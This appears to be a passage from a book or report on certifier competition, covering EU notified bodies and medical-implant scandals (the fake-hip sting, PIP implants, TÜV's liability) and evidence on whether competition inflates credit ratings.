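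The American firm Zimmer used this kind of argument for an all-metal hip that a European body certified in 2003 without clinical evidence of its safety. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists describes the case in *How Lobbying Blocked European Safety Checks For Dangerous Medical Implants*, part of its 2018 Implant Files. Jürgen Thoma received the hip in 2005. Metal debris entered the surrounding tissue, and surgeons replaced the joint in 2009. In 2018 a German judge ruled that the hip should not have been on the market and awarded Thoma €25,000. Zimmer denied that the hip was defective and appealed.

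### One market, many authorities

A manufacturer could hire any notified body in any member state. *Undercover action* (Godlee, 2012) counted 78 of them. A certificate issued in Bratislava was as valid in Germany as one issued in Munich, so manufacturers had reason to compare bodies on price, speed and strictness. Surgeons and hospitals had less reason to compare them, because the CE mark looked the same whoever had approved the device, apart from a four-digit code identifying the body. Patients might never see the mark. A body could therefore win clients by being easy to deal with, but could expect little reward from patients for being strict.

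National authorities could have corrected this by supervising their own bodies closely, but most of the patients they protected would have lived in other countries. Slovakia, for example, has about 1 percent of the EU's population. If a Slovak body approved a faulty hip implant that sold evenly across the Union, about 99 of every 100 injured patients would live elsewhere, while the fees and jobs stayed in Slovakia. If the Slovak authority had been strict, manufacturers would mostly have moved to bodies in other countries. Authorities in those countries had no say over the Slovak body, and could act against the implant only once they had reason to think it dangerous.

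By 2008, according to ICIJ, European Commission officials had learned that notified bodies competing for business were routinely certifying new high-risk implants without seeing supporting evidence. One remedy they proposed was to have the European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs, assess such devices instead, which would have ended competition for the riskiest products. Of about 200 responses to the proposals, 117 came from manufacturers, trade associations, notified bodies, consultants and experts, and only 33 from healthcare workers and academics. Industry and the notified bodies firmly rejected giving the agency this role, while doctors, academics and patients largely supported it.

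The Commission's 2012 proposals left notified bodies in charge. Its officials argued that a central regulator would burden the EU budget and slow innovation, and pointed out that a new device could reach European hospitals for less than €10 million, while a new drug cost about €1 billion to develop. These concerns are legitimate, and delay can also harm patients who need a new device. But the manufacturers who made the same argument stood to gain from it, as did the notified bodies.

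Competition also affected what counted as a device. In 2012 a Dutch engineer, Maikel Hendriks, obtained a CE certificate from ECM, a notified body in Aachen, for a cranberry pill against urinary infections. European food regulators had barred such claims for cranberry products, but the ban did not cover medical devices. Competitors soon brought out their own cranberry "devices", approved by bodies in France and the United Kingdom. The Commission closed the loophole in 2017. The later approvals resemble a race to the bottom, in which one body's lenient reading spreads to others, although ICIJ gives no evidence of why the later bodies agreed. They may have thought it unfair to refuse a manufacturer when a rival was already selling a similar product.

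### The fictitious hip

In 2012, reporters from the medical journal *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as representatives of a Chinese manufacturer and approached 14 notified bodies in five countries, seeking a CE mark for a fictitious hip implant called the Changi TMH. They modeled it on a metal-on-metal hip recalled in 2010. According to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), their file described tests in which the implant produced potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body.

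The Daily Telegraph's *Faulty medical implants investigation* (2012) and Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* include more of the conversations. The table draws on these accounts and ICIJ's.

| Body or agent | What the reporters heard | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| EVPU, Slovakia | Its price was "good" and its work "very fast". It would "cross the line" and give advice, which the rules forbid | Declined to comment |
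| ITC, Czech Republic | It was on the side of the manufacturer, "not on the side of patients" | Said it had complied with the law |
| ITC's representative in Seoul | No application had ever failed. Certification cost $17,000 and consultancy another $12,000 | Called the meeting "simply a private talk" |
| BS Certification Services, Hong Kong, partner of the Slovak body 3eC | Its clients had a "100 per cent success rate" | None reported |
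| SGS, Hungary | How to sell a Chinese-made hip under a European company's name | Said its technical review would have stopped the hip |
| Two Turkish bodies | They would loosen requirements to speed up approval | None reported |

Certificates cost between €2,750 and €50,000, with further charges for annual checks. The most expensive body charged about 18 times as much as the cheapest for a certificate with the same legal effect. The Seoul office quoted about four times the price suggested in the Czech Republic, which suggests that clients also paid for confidence in the result. An employee in Seoul described catering to manufacturers, telling the reporters that Europe was easier than the United States because the manufacturer paid the notified body, which therefore wanted the application to succeed.

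The Seoul office had two companies, one for certification and one for consultancy. Its president called them separate, but an employee told the reporters that the same people worked for both. A certifier that also sells advice has the conflict of interest that the Sarbanes–Oxley Act tried to remove from company audits, and here the assessors could have judged a file they had helped to write. Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* (2013), a short summary of the newspaper's findings, adds that one body varied its fee according to whether the application passed, which gave it a direct financial incentive to be lenient.

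Only one body, which ICIJ names as EVPU, looked at the full file. Godlee, who was the BMJ's editor, writes that it was happy with the design and would approve the hip subject to manufacturing documents and a factory visit. EVPU had not yet issued a certificate, and a visit would have revealed that there was no factory. But the hip's fault lay in its design, which EVPU had already accepted.

The other conversations are weaker evidence. As SGS argued, an assessor may not do what a salesman promised at a first meeting. High pass rates could also result from help that applicants received before submission. The Hong Kong agent told the reporters that he checked each file before it reached the notified body and told the client what was missing, so weak applications would have improved before anyone assessed them. The reporters also chose which bodies to approach, many of them in eastern Europe,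 so their results cannot show how common such behavior was among all 78.

When manufacturers shop for a certifier, however, the most lenient body matters more than the average one, because a manufacturer needs only one certificate, which is valid throughout the EU. According to Mesh Medical Device News Desk, only four of the 14 bodies raised concerns about the implant. A manufacturer that picked two of the 14 at random would have had a 93 percent chance of finding at least one that raised none. Manufacturers could not legally apply to several bodies at once, but they could learn a good deal about how demanding each would be by requesting a quotation.

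The bodies' national overseers did not all accept the findings. *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate*, from Hungary's Ministry of Human Resources, summarizes an inquiry by the country's health authorization office. The inquiry found that Hungarian bodies had known of the hip's risks and had issued no certificate, contract or offer. This doesn't contradict the reporters, who had mostly recorded conversations and had not claimed to hold a Hungarian certificate. National authorities also have little to gain from finding fault with their own country's certifiers.

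Team-NB, the trade association of notified bodies, also replied, in *Team NB position regarding the Telegraph article*. It noted that the number of bodies had almost doubled as countries joined the EU. It supported stronger, uniform supervision by member states and the Commission, and its members agreed to make a voluntary code of conduct mandatory for themselves. A shared code can keep members from undercutting one another, as IACS's common rules do for ships, but it doesn't bind bodies that choose not to join.

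### The PIP breast implants

By the time of the hip investigation, Europe was already dealing with a much larger failure. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer founded in 1991, sold silicone breast implants around the world. Around 2000 its managers began filling some of them with a cheap industrial silicone in place of the approved medical gel. Because they did this at random, a woman could not find out which kind she had without an operation to remove it.

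In March 2010 French inspectors uncovered the fraud after reports of unusual rupture rates. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*, PIP had sold nearly a million of the implants since 2001 to an estimated 400,000 women, most in Latin America. More than half of the 30,000 women affected in France had them removed, and health authorities counted 7,500 Frenchwomen with ruptures, leaks, inflammation or other problems. PIP went bankrupt, and in 2016 an appeal court sentenced its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

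The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had assessed PIP's quality system and design file and monitored its factory. Le Quotidien du Médecin counts 13 checks between October 1997 and January 2010, while Verbruggen and van Leeuwen count eight assessments between 1998 and 2008. TÜV's auditors told PIP in advance about each of those eight visits. They never physically examined an implant and, in Elisabeth Schmitt's account, never audited the company's business records.

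An announced audit of a quality system can find careless record-keeping or untrained staff, because a careless company does not know what it is doing wrong, but such audits are poor at detecting fraud. PIP's staff knew when the auditors would arrive and hid the homemade gel before each annual visit. The procedures and design file that TÜV approved were in order, but they described the authorized gel. In the earlier model, p, the chance that a false certificate comes to light, was close to zero as long as the auditors looked only at what PIP chose to show them.

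French judges concluded that comparing gel purchases with implant production would have exposed the fraud. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) describes an obvious mismatch over several years between the gel bought from the only authorized supplier and the number of implants made. For example, if each implant holds 300 grams of gel, a factory that makes 10,000 implants needs three tonnes, and an auditor who finds purchases of only one tonne has to ask where the rest came from. In the judges' view, noticing the mismatch would have called for unannounced visits, which would inevitably have revealed the hidden gel.

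Sources disagree about whether PIP's records revealed its fraud. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write that PIP kept its industrial silicone out of the records and falsified invoices so that its purchases of medical gel looked sufficient. A German appeal court thought the fraud so sophisticated that nobody could have expected TÜV to find it. The French courts later reached the opposite conclusion. According to *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, the recorded purchases of authorized gel were too small for PIP's output, and there were none in 2004. PIP had not hidden these figures, and the auditors had access to them.

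The auditors had also repeatedly noted serious departures from the approved procedures for sterilizing implants, reporting incidents and handling complaints. The judges found that staff of TÜV Rheinland France, the subcontractor whose auditors took part in the visits, had played down these departures, recommended keeping the certificate and grown steadily closer to PIP.

This resembles catering, but it is not clear that competition caused it. PIP did not shop for a more lenient certifier, and an inspector who visits the same factory for ten years can grow friendly with its managers even without fear of losing the client. Competition may have had more effect on inspection methods in general than on how this one client was treated. The directive allowed unannounced visits but generally did not require them, so if one body had made them routine, its clients could have avoided them by switching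 to another. ABS faced the same difficulty when it proposed stricter surveys of old tankers, and it did not introduce them alone.

### Liability of the certifier

Since PIP was bankrupt, many women sued its certifier, TÜV Rheinland. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed, claimed €40,000. The first German court dismissed her claim in 2013 because she could not show that her health had been harmed or that her own implants contained industrial gel, and because TÜV had not broken any of its obligations. The appeal court held that TÜV owed no duty to the women who used PIP's products, because it assessed PIP so that PIP could sell them.

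Germany's federal court then asked the EU's highest court what the directive required. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check business records, but had to take all the steps needed to fulfill their obligations if they had evidence that a device might not comply. The judges also held, contrary to the German appeal court, that notified bodies' work was meant to protect patients. They left national law to determine when a body that failed in its duties had to pay damages.

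A body must investigate when it has evidence of a problem, so it can reduce its duties and save money by examining less and finding less evidence. The ruling's requirement of due diligence limits that incentive but does not remove it, and the French decisions limit it further. The Aix judges held that a certifier of products suspected of posing risks, such as breast implants, had to check where the raw materials came from. The Cour de cassation treated the gel figures as evidence in themselves, so an auditor who had them and did not compare them with output could not plead ignorance.

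French courts took ten years to settle whether TÜV was liable. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon held it liable in a case brought by distributors and several hundred patients. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overturned that decision in 2015. The Cour de cassation quashed the Aix decision in 2018, and the case went to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021). Meanwhile, women with other claims had won in Toulon in 2017. In February 2021 the Aix court ruled against TÜV, accepting claims from 13,456 women and confirming provisional payments of €3,000 each for anxiety, about €40 million in all. It rejected claims from 6,205 others because their documents did not establish that they had the implant TÜV had certified.

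The Paris judges also held TÜV liable, but only from 1 September 2006. The Cour de cassation rejected that limit in May 2023 because the gel figures had been suspicious before that date. It made TÜV's liability final and sent the remaining questions to an appeal court in Lyon. It also held that women and distributors outside the EU could claim, since they had also trusted the CE mark. TÜV's lawyer objected that PIP, the real culprit, was missing from the proceedings and that the rulings left much to be argued again. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two further Cour de cassation decisions, of 31 January and 5 June 2024, confirming that a certifier can be liable for failing to make inspections that could have revealed a defect.

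As in the *Erika* case, French courts made a negligent certifier compensate people who had never hired it. The payments probably deter less than their size suggests because they come so late. With the earlier model's discount factor of 0.9, a euro that a certifier expects to pay in 13 years, the time between the discovery of the fraud and the 2023 ruling, is worth only about 25 cents to it today. The outcome also depended on the country. The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, which compared France and Germany before the EU judgment, reported that every German court that had ruled on PIP by then had cleared TÜV.

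### Fewer bodies, more scrutiny

From 2013 the EU tightened its supervision of notified bodies by introducing joint assessments, in which experts from the Commission and other member states examine a body together with its national authority. These assessments involve countries whose patients would bear most of the harm from a lax body and that gain nothing from its fees. The Commission also called on notified bodies to make unannounced audits of manufacturers. When all bodies make them, a manufacturer can't avoid them by switching to another body.

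The number of notified bodies for the Medical Devices Directive fell from 75 before the scrutiny that followed the hip investigation to 58 several years later, according to *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe*, an article on medical software. Regulation 2017/745 then required every body to apply for designation again under stricter requirements. The British body BSI was the first to succeed, in January 2019. By February 2020, only 11 bodies had been designated.

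If all the old bodies' clients had needed new certificates at once, the drop from 58 to 11 notified bodies would have given each remaining body more than five times as much work. The EU avoided this by letting devices with old certificates stay on the market for a time, and in 2023 it postponed the deadlines again because the new system could not certify them all quickly enough. The burden of stricter oversight therefore fell partly on manufacturers waiting for an assessment and on patients waiting for their products.

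The shortage also made clients' threats to leave less effective. A body with a long queue can replace a departing client at once, so it gains almost nothing by giving in to a client's demands. Scarcity can make certifiers stricter even without better supervision, but it also helps slow or careless ones keep their clients.

Bodies with a poor record could still be designated. Medtech Insight's *EU Designates First Czech Notified Body Under MDR* reports that ITC, whose official had told the undercover reporters that it sided with manufacturers, became the 35th body designated under the new Regulation. ITC may have reformed, or the new assessment may not have been very demanding, and the designation alone does not show which.

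ITC's published conditions show a different approach to shopping. ITC can refuse a manufacturer that has not truthfully disclosed an earlier application to another body that ended in withdrawal or rejection, so a manufacturer turned down elsewhere can't present the same file to ITC as if it were new. The rule covers only formal applications, so a manufacturer can still ask several bodies how strict they would be and apply to the mildest. ITC also lists its own limited staff capacity as a ground for refusal, which would be surprising from a body whose agents had been advertising a perfect success rate.

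In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the Regulation. Less paperwork could shorten the queues without weakening certification. Cutting joint assessments or unannounced audits would be riskier, because these checks make a false certificate more likely to be caught, and notified bodies would again have a reason to offer easier terms once competition for clients resumed.

### Comparing Europe with the United States

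The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a public agency, assesses high-risk devices itself, so a manufacturer cannot look for a more lenient reviewer. Comparing how often devices from the US and EU systems fail might therefore measure the effect of competition. Both sides of the debate over European reform used such comparisons.

Industry groups relied on studies by the Boston Consulting Group, which found that Europe approved complex devices faster than the United States and had the same number of recalls for serious risks. The Commission cited these studies in 2012 when it decided against a central regulator, but did not mention that industry lobby groups had paid for them. When the same work came up in the US Senate in 2011, House Democrats challenged its methods, and the editors of several leading medical journals criticized it. In May 2012 the FDA published a list of a dozen unsafe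 or ineffective devices that Europe had approved and the United States had not.

Neither comparison is good evidence. The FDA's list consists of failures chosen to make a point, and leaves out the useful devices that Europeans received earlier. The recall figures count only the faults that somebody noticed and acted on, so a country that looks less carefully will have fewer recalls and its devices will appear safer. The number of devices on the EU market, which is needed to calculate a recall rate, is also uncertain. Regulators in some countries told ICIJ that it was about 500,000, while an American expert committee heard evidence that it was about 750,000. Using the second figure instead of the first lowers any European recall rate by a third.

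Even a careful study of recalls would compare the whole EU and US systems, which differ in more than competition among reviewers. The FDA demands rigorous tests for very innovative devices. The EU demanded less, and this difference would remain even if it had only one notified body. Manufacturers also tend to launch new products in Europe first. Early versions are more likely to have undiscovered faults, so Europe would see more failures even if its reviewers were as careful as the FDA's. Cohen and Billingsley's *Europeans are left to their own devices* quotes an industry report describing European rules as serving "one key goal: innovation". A system that accepts more risk in exchange for speed will have more failures whether or not its certifiers compete. The American system is not always strict either, since thousands of devices reach the US market without clinical trials.

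A better test would stay within the EU, where all notified bodies apply the same law. It would compare failure rates among similar devices certified by cheap and expensive bodies, or follow manufacturers that switched bodies. That requires records of which body certified each device and how often the device failed, and these are not public. Manufacturers must report suspected incidents to national authorities, which keep the reports confidential. German officials received 14,034 reports in 2017, almost three times as many as nine years earlier. Several other countries attributed similar increases partly to better reporting. When ICIJ's partners asked regulators in 16 European countries for detailed data, all refused or gave incomplete or heavily redacted answers. Belgian officials estimated that redacting the confidential parts would take one person 5,489 days.

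## Credit ratings of companies and insurers

When a company defaults on its bonds, the default is public and anyone can look up the grades that rating agencies had given it. Economists can therefore measure how competition affects rating agencies much more closely than they can for notified bodies, because records of failures in the devices that notified bodies certify are confidential.

### What a rating is and why issuers need one

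A credit rating is a private agency's graded opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch use a scale that runs from AAA, the safest, through AA, A, BBB, BB and B down to D, for a borrower that has already defaulted. Plus and minus signs split most grades into three steps, called notches. Moody's uses slightly different letters for much the same scale. Investors treat BBB− and above as investment grade, and the rest as speculative grade, or junk. The client is the issuer, the company that sells the bond, and the relying parties are mainly investors. A rating agency can be lenient by a single notch, whereas a notified body has to either certify a hip implant or refuse it.

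Many investors need ratings to comply with regulations. Banks and insurers must hold more capital against lower-rated bonds, and many pension funds and money market funds are barred from buying junk bonds. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) decides whose ratings count for these rules by designating agencies as Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations. This designation is the main example of what Partnoy called a regulatory license.

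The effect of the license became visible in February 2003, when the SEC designated a fourth agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS) of Canada. DBRS had already rated many companies, and the designation changed only the legal force of those ratings. *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (Kisgen and Strahan, 2009) found that bond yields, the returns investors demand, then moved in the direction of DBRS's ratings. *Do Credit Rating Agencies Inflate Their Ratings?* (Bae, Driss and Roberts, 2017), a review of the research, reports that borrowing became cheaper only for companies that DBRS had rated higher than Moody's and S&P had. If investors had just come to respect DBRS more, its low ratings would have raised yields too.

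Ratings can also inform investors even when they have no legal force. In 1909 John Moody published the first letter grades for railroad bonds. No rule referred to these grades, and they rested largely on public information. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2023) found in *The Value of Ratings* that yields rose on bonds that Moody graded lower than their market price implied.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told the SEC to remove requirements to use ratings, partly on the theory that issuers or investors would keep paying for useful ratings. Kurlat and Veldkamp (2011), in *De-regulating Markets for Financial Information*, explain why they might not. An issuer may not pay for a rating if it expects some investors to buy ratings anyway, and many investors may not pay because they can infer from the price part of what others have learned. Removing the requirements would end demand for worthless ratings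 but could also reduce demand for useful ones.

### How issuers came to pay

Agencies at first sold their ratings to investors in printed manuals. Moody's switched to charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. The economist Lawrence White, cited in the 2017 review, gives two reasons for the change. Photocopiers let investors copy manuals that others had bought, and the bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad in 1970 made issuers anxious to prove that their own debt was sound. Since then investors have generally read the ratings for free.

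In 2008 S&P charged companies up to 4.25 basis points (hundredths of one percent) of a bond's value to rate it, with a minimum of $67,500 (Becker and Milbourn 2011, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*). Rating a $500 million bond would have cost up to $212,500. The agencies use an issuer's confidential information only if the issuer pays. Paying therefore gets the issuer a better-informed rating and possibly a more favorable one, and the two effects are hard to separate.

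### Fitch's growth and the ratings of its rivals

Moody's and S&P dominated credit ratings for decades. Fitch, founded in 1913, stayed small until new managers recapitalized it in 1989. It then grew, partly through mergers. Its share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Its growth varied by industry. Between 1995–2000 and 2001–2006, its average share rose from 17 to 42 percent in real estate but only from 12 to 15 percent in the main transport industry group.

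Becker and Milbourn used this unevenness to measure the effect of competition. They computed Fitch's share of bond ratings in 24 industries for each year from 1995 to 2006, using about 1.1 million ratings, and asked how S&P and Moody's rated companies and bonds where Fitch was strong. In simplified form, their test for companies was

S&P's rating = b × (Fitch's share) + industry effect + year effect + the company's finances + error

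The industry effect removes lasting differences between industries, and the year effect removes changes common to all of them. A positive b means that S&P's ratings rose more in industries where Fitch gained more.

With controls only for industry and year, b was 1.325. This means that when Fitch's share was one standard deviation (14.2 percentage points) higher, ratings were 0.19 notches higher on average, as if S&P had raised one company in five by a notch. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself over time and added 18 measures of its finances, the effect fell to one company in nine and was significant only at the 10 percent level. For individual bonds, it was about one in 17.

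Two further tests suggested that ratings were less accurate where Fitch had a larger market share. The link between a bond's rating and its yield was about a third weaker in an industry and year with a high Fitch share (the 75th percentile) than in one with a low share (the 25th). S&P's ratings also seemed to predict default less well. Speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade ones to default within three years where Fitch's share was low (13.3 percent), but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high (30.8 percent).

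This drop from 7.7 to 2.2, apparently the most damaging result, is weaker evidence of lenient grading than it seems. The published coefficients imply that the three-year default rate of investment-grade companies rose from about 0.3 to 0.5 percent, while that of speculative-grade companies fell from about 2.4 to 1.0 percent. If S&P had loosened its grading, both rates would have risen, because the companies it moved up to investment grade would have been riskier than those they joined and safer than those they left behind. Most of the drop came from speculative-grade companies defaulting less often, which lenient grading cannot cause. The comparison also did not control for the year, and Fitch's share was highest late in the period, so a run of good years could have produced much of the change.

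The predictive power of ratings still fell by nearly two-thirds with controls for year, industry and company finances. When Becker and Milbourn also let the link between rating and default differ by industry and year, the effect shrank and was again significant only at the 10 percent level. Their data included only 186 defaults, 40 of them by companies rated investment grade three years earlier.

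Becker and Milbourn argue that competition reduces the future profits an agency can earn from a good reputation, which gives it less reason to rate honestly. They think ratings shopping played little part, because S&P and Moody's have a policy of rating essentially every taxable corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. A company therefore can't suppress a bad rating from either agency.

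### Whether industry differences explain the result

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, also measured competition by Fitch's market share, and controlled for industry characteristics that researchers cannot observe directly. They found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings, and concluded that competition does not inflate ratings.

They object that something about an industry may affect both its ratings and Fitch's share. Suppose that mergers turn an industry of many weak companies into a few large, sound ones. Ratings rise because the companies are safer. Fitch's share rises too, because the remaining companies borrow in larger amounts and buy a third rating to reassure investors. Both would rise without any agency relaxing its standards. An industry effect like the one in the formula would not correct for this, because it accounts only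 for traits of the industry that don't change over time.

Becker and Milbourn had foreseen part of the problem. They checked whether Fitch's share moved with an industry's debt, its profits or the number of ratings issued, and found almost nothing. They also replaced Fitch's actual share with a predicted one, drawn as a straight line from its 1995 level in each industry to 35.3 percent in 2006:

predicted share = s + (t / 11) × (0.353 − s)

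where s is the share in 1995 and t the number of years since then. An industry that started at 9 percent would gain about 2.4 points a year, and one that started at 30 percent about half a point. Nothing that happened after 1995 in a particular industry can influence this prediction, and it gave even larger effects than the actual shares. But a straight line for each industry will also match any other steady trend in that industry, such as a slow improvement in its companies' credit. It therefore does little to answer an objection about industries that change over time. Becker and Milbourn themselves advise against relying on the size of these estimates.

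The paper's best way to separate Fitch's effect from industry-wide changes is to compare companies within the same industry and year. Heavily indebted companies, which care most about their ratings, had higher ratings relative to others in their industry where Fitch was strong. This is consistent with agencies catering to companies, though some industry changes could also help indebted companies in particular. The comparison shows only which companies gained relative to others, not whether ratings rose on average.

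The yield result can be doubted for a different reason. Yields on good and bad bonds move closer together whenever investors are confident, so ratings can be as accurate as before and still make less difference to yields.

Studies of other markets mostly support Becker and Milbourn's result. Bae had disputed that result for Fitch, but Bae, Driss and Roberts (2019), in *Does competition affect ratings quality?*, report that DBRS's ratings of Canadian corporate bonds became more favorable and less informative as competition from the much larger S&P increased. A small agency has less reputation to lose, as in the model by Camanho and colleagues, where the effect of a new rival depends on its standing. Leniency can also be profitable. When Moody's and Fitch recalibrated their ratings of American municipal bonds in 2010, their clients got better grades, and *Do Rating Agencies Benefit* found that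 the two agencies then earned larger fees and gained market share.

*Market Power and Credit Rating Standards* (Hung, Kraft and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens when the big agencies face less competition. It covers 3,714 companies in 27 developed markets from 1994 to 2016. A typical increase in S&P's regional market share was associated with ratings 0.64 notches lower in the United States and 1.34 notches lower elsewhere.

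They also used a change in Japan as a natural experiment. In 2007 the SEC designated the Japan Credit Rating Agency (JCR), and S&P's and Moody's ratings of Japanese companies then became more generous than their ratings of other companies in the region. The market shares in HKUST's *Market Power and Credit Ratings Globally and Japan* (2023) make this experiment less clean, because JCR's new status can hardly have been the only reason for the decline in S&P's share in Japan. That share had peaked at 79 percent in 2004, three years before the designation, and JCR's share fell from about 70 to 60 percent after it.

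The evidence favors a modest version of Becker and Milbourn's claim. Competition probably made corporate ratings more generous by a fraction of a notch, mostly where the client or the agency had the most to gain. This did not become a race to the bottom. Hung and colleagues found that, for companies with similar finances, S&P's American ratings were 2.6 notches lower in 2016 than in 1994, so standards tightened while Fitch was growing.

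Those lower ratings were not necessarily more accurate. American default rates fell over the same period, and companies rated lower than their finances predicted later borrowed less. Hung and colleagues note that agencies suffer for ratings that prove too high but not for those that prove too low. An agency protected from competition may therefore rate too harshly, which hurts sound borrowers.

### A strict newcomer in insurer ratings

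Insurance buyers depend on the insurer being able to pay claims years later. A.M. Best was the only agency rating insurers' ability to do so until S&P entered the market. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012), in *Information effect of entry into credit ratings market*, found that S&P set a higher standard than A.M. Best for a similar grade.

Their explanation starts from the monopolist, which gives insurers of quite different strength the same grade. Suppose that A.M. Best gives an A to every insurer with a 0.2 to 1 percent chance of failure, and that these insurers are spread evenly over that range. Customers who see an A assume a 0.6 percent risk. This is three times the true risk of the safest insurers, which therefore lose business.

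A newcomer could attract insurers by being stricter than A.M. Best. If it gave its own A to the same insurers, customers would learn nothing new and nobody would pay for the rating. If it were more lenient, its A would be worth less than the one those insurers already had. But if it gave an A only to insurers below 0.4 percent, customers would estimate their average at about 0.3 percent, and those insurers would gladly pay for the distinction. Insurers with only A.M. Best's A would then look worse than before, at 0.7 percent.

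To test this, Doherty and colleagues modeled what rating each insurer ought to have. The insurers that asked S&P for a second rating were better than the average insurer with the same A.M. Best grade. That alone could make S&P's clients look strong, even if both agencies applied the same standard. But S&P also applied a stricter standard, giving lower grades than A.M. Best to insurers of equal quality. An earlier version of the paper, *Competition among rating agencies and information disclosure* (2008), concludes that the same grade from two agencies may mean different risks. However, *Who monitors climate risk of financial institutions?* (Basten and Kartasheva, 2025) finds that A.M. Best judges insurers' exposure to natural catastrophes more strictly than American regulators do in their capital standards.

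The results for insurers and bond issuers differ partly because the two groups sought a new rater for different reasons. Strong insurers went to S&P to distinguish themselves from weaker ones. Becker and Milbourn found that bond issuers with relatively low grades from S&P and Moody's were more likely to have a Fitch rating. Fitch rated the same bonds 0.2 notches higher on average than S&P and Moody's did.

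Index rules help explain what those issuers wanted. Until July 2005, the Lehman bond index, which many investors followed, classified a bond by the lower of its Moody's and S&P ratings. After that it used the middle of three ratings, including Fitch's. A bond rated BB+ by Moody's and BBB− by S&P was junk under the old method. Under the new one it counted as investment grade if Fitch rated it BBB− or higher, so a stricter Fitch rating would not have helped the issuer. According to the 2017 review, Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann found that adding a Fitch rating lowered yields only when it broke a tie of this kind, by about 40 basis points. On a $500 million bond this saves the issuer $2 million a year, many times the price of a rating.

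A strict certifier can therefore enter the market only if strong clients gain by standing out and those who rely on grades know that some certifiers' grades mean more than others'. A rule that treats all approved certifiers' grades as equal works against both conditions, because a weaker client gets the same legal benefit from a lenient certifier as a stronger client gets from a strict one. A law that accepted a pass from any licensed AI verifier would have the same effect unless buyers or insurers looked at which verifier had issued it.

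Strong clients can also push an existing agency to be more accurate if they can borrow elsewhere. *Competition in lending and credit ratings* (Ahmed, 2014) models a monopoly agency whose ratings give investors little information as long as bank loans are expensive. When bank loans become cheaper, good borrowers can leave the bond market, and the ratings become more informative.

### Whether it matters who pays

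From 1970 to 1974, Moody's charged issuers for ratings while S&P still charged investors. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P also began charging issuers, so bond quality cannot explain differences between the ratings. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch and no different afterwards.

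S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that had lower credit quality or from which it could expect higher fees. If S&P had simply adjusted its scale to match its rival's, ratings would have risen for all bonds. Paying issuers may also have begun to share confidential good news, but there is no obvious reason why such news would have been concentrated among the bonds with the highest fees.

Later comparisons use Egan-Jones, a smaller agency paid by investors. The 2017 review describes one by Strobl and Xia that covers 1999 to 2009. S&P rated issuers more generously relative to Egan-Jones when they were likely to borrow again soon, divided their rating business among several agencies, or had recently appointed a chief executive or finance chief who might change agencies. Each of these conditions raised S&P's ratings by about a fifth of a notch. Strobl and Xia found no sign that investors took this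 into account, but *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, by Badoer, Demiroglu and James, found that investors charge more to issuers that S&P rates higher than Egan-Jones does.

A client that never threatens to leave can also get lenient treatment. The 2017 review cites Mählmann, who found that issuers that had been with their agency for 11 years were rated about 0.6 notches higher than similar issuers in their first year, but were no less likely to default. This difference is larger than most estimates of Fitch's effect. Similarly, auditors from TÜV Rheinland France grew closer to the implant maker PIP over years of visits.

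Payment by the issuer also has an advantage, because the agency sees confidential information. HKUST's *When Credit Ratings Predict Fraud* (2025) cites Parmalat, the Italian dairy company that collapsed in a fraud, where rating agencies had noticed trouble that many stock analysts missed. In October 2000, an American rule barred companies from giving information selectively to favored investors and analysts, but it exempted rating agencies. Rating changes then became more informative, according to a study by Jorion and colleagues cited in the 2017 review.

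Xia (2014) studied how S&P, which is paid by the companies it rates, changed its ratings of companies after Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors, began to cover them. S&P's ratings became lower on average and followed changes in credit risk more closely, and the market reacted more strongly when S&P changed them. Egan-Jones may have chosen companies that investors had begun to worry about, in which case S&P might have become more careful about them anyway.

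Even so, this is the opposite of what Becker and Milbourn found for Fitch. A rival paid by issuers can take a client from S&P by offering a better grade. A rival paid by investors has little to offer the client, but it publishes or sells a second opinion that exposes S&P's mistakes. In the earlier model's terms, Fitch put S&P's future profit at risk, while Egan-Jones, whose rating works much like a re-check, raised p, the chance that relying parties notice a false certificate.

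Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors, with three agencies paid by issuers and found that neither payment model produced stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often but also reversed them more often. S&P and Fitch are both paid by issuers, so the differences between them show that the payment model alone does not determine how careful an agency is.

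Investors may also want lenient ratings. If an insurer must hold less capital against a BBB bond than a BB one, it gains when an agency upgrades a bond that still pays a high yield. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade such bonds. Having investors pay instead of issuers thus removes one reason for leniency but leaves the one created by rules that rely on ratings.

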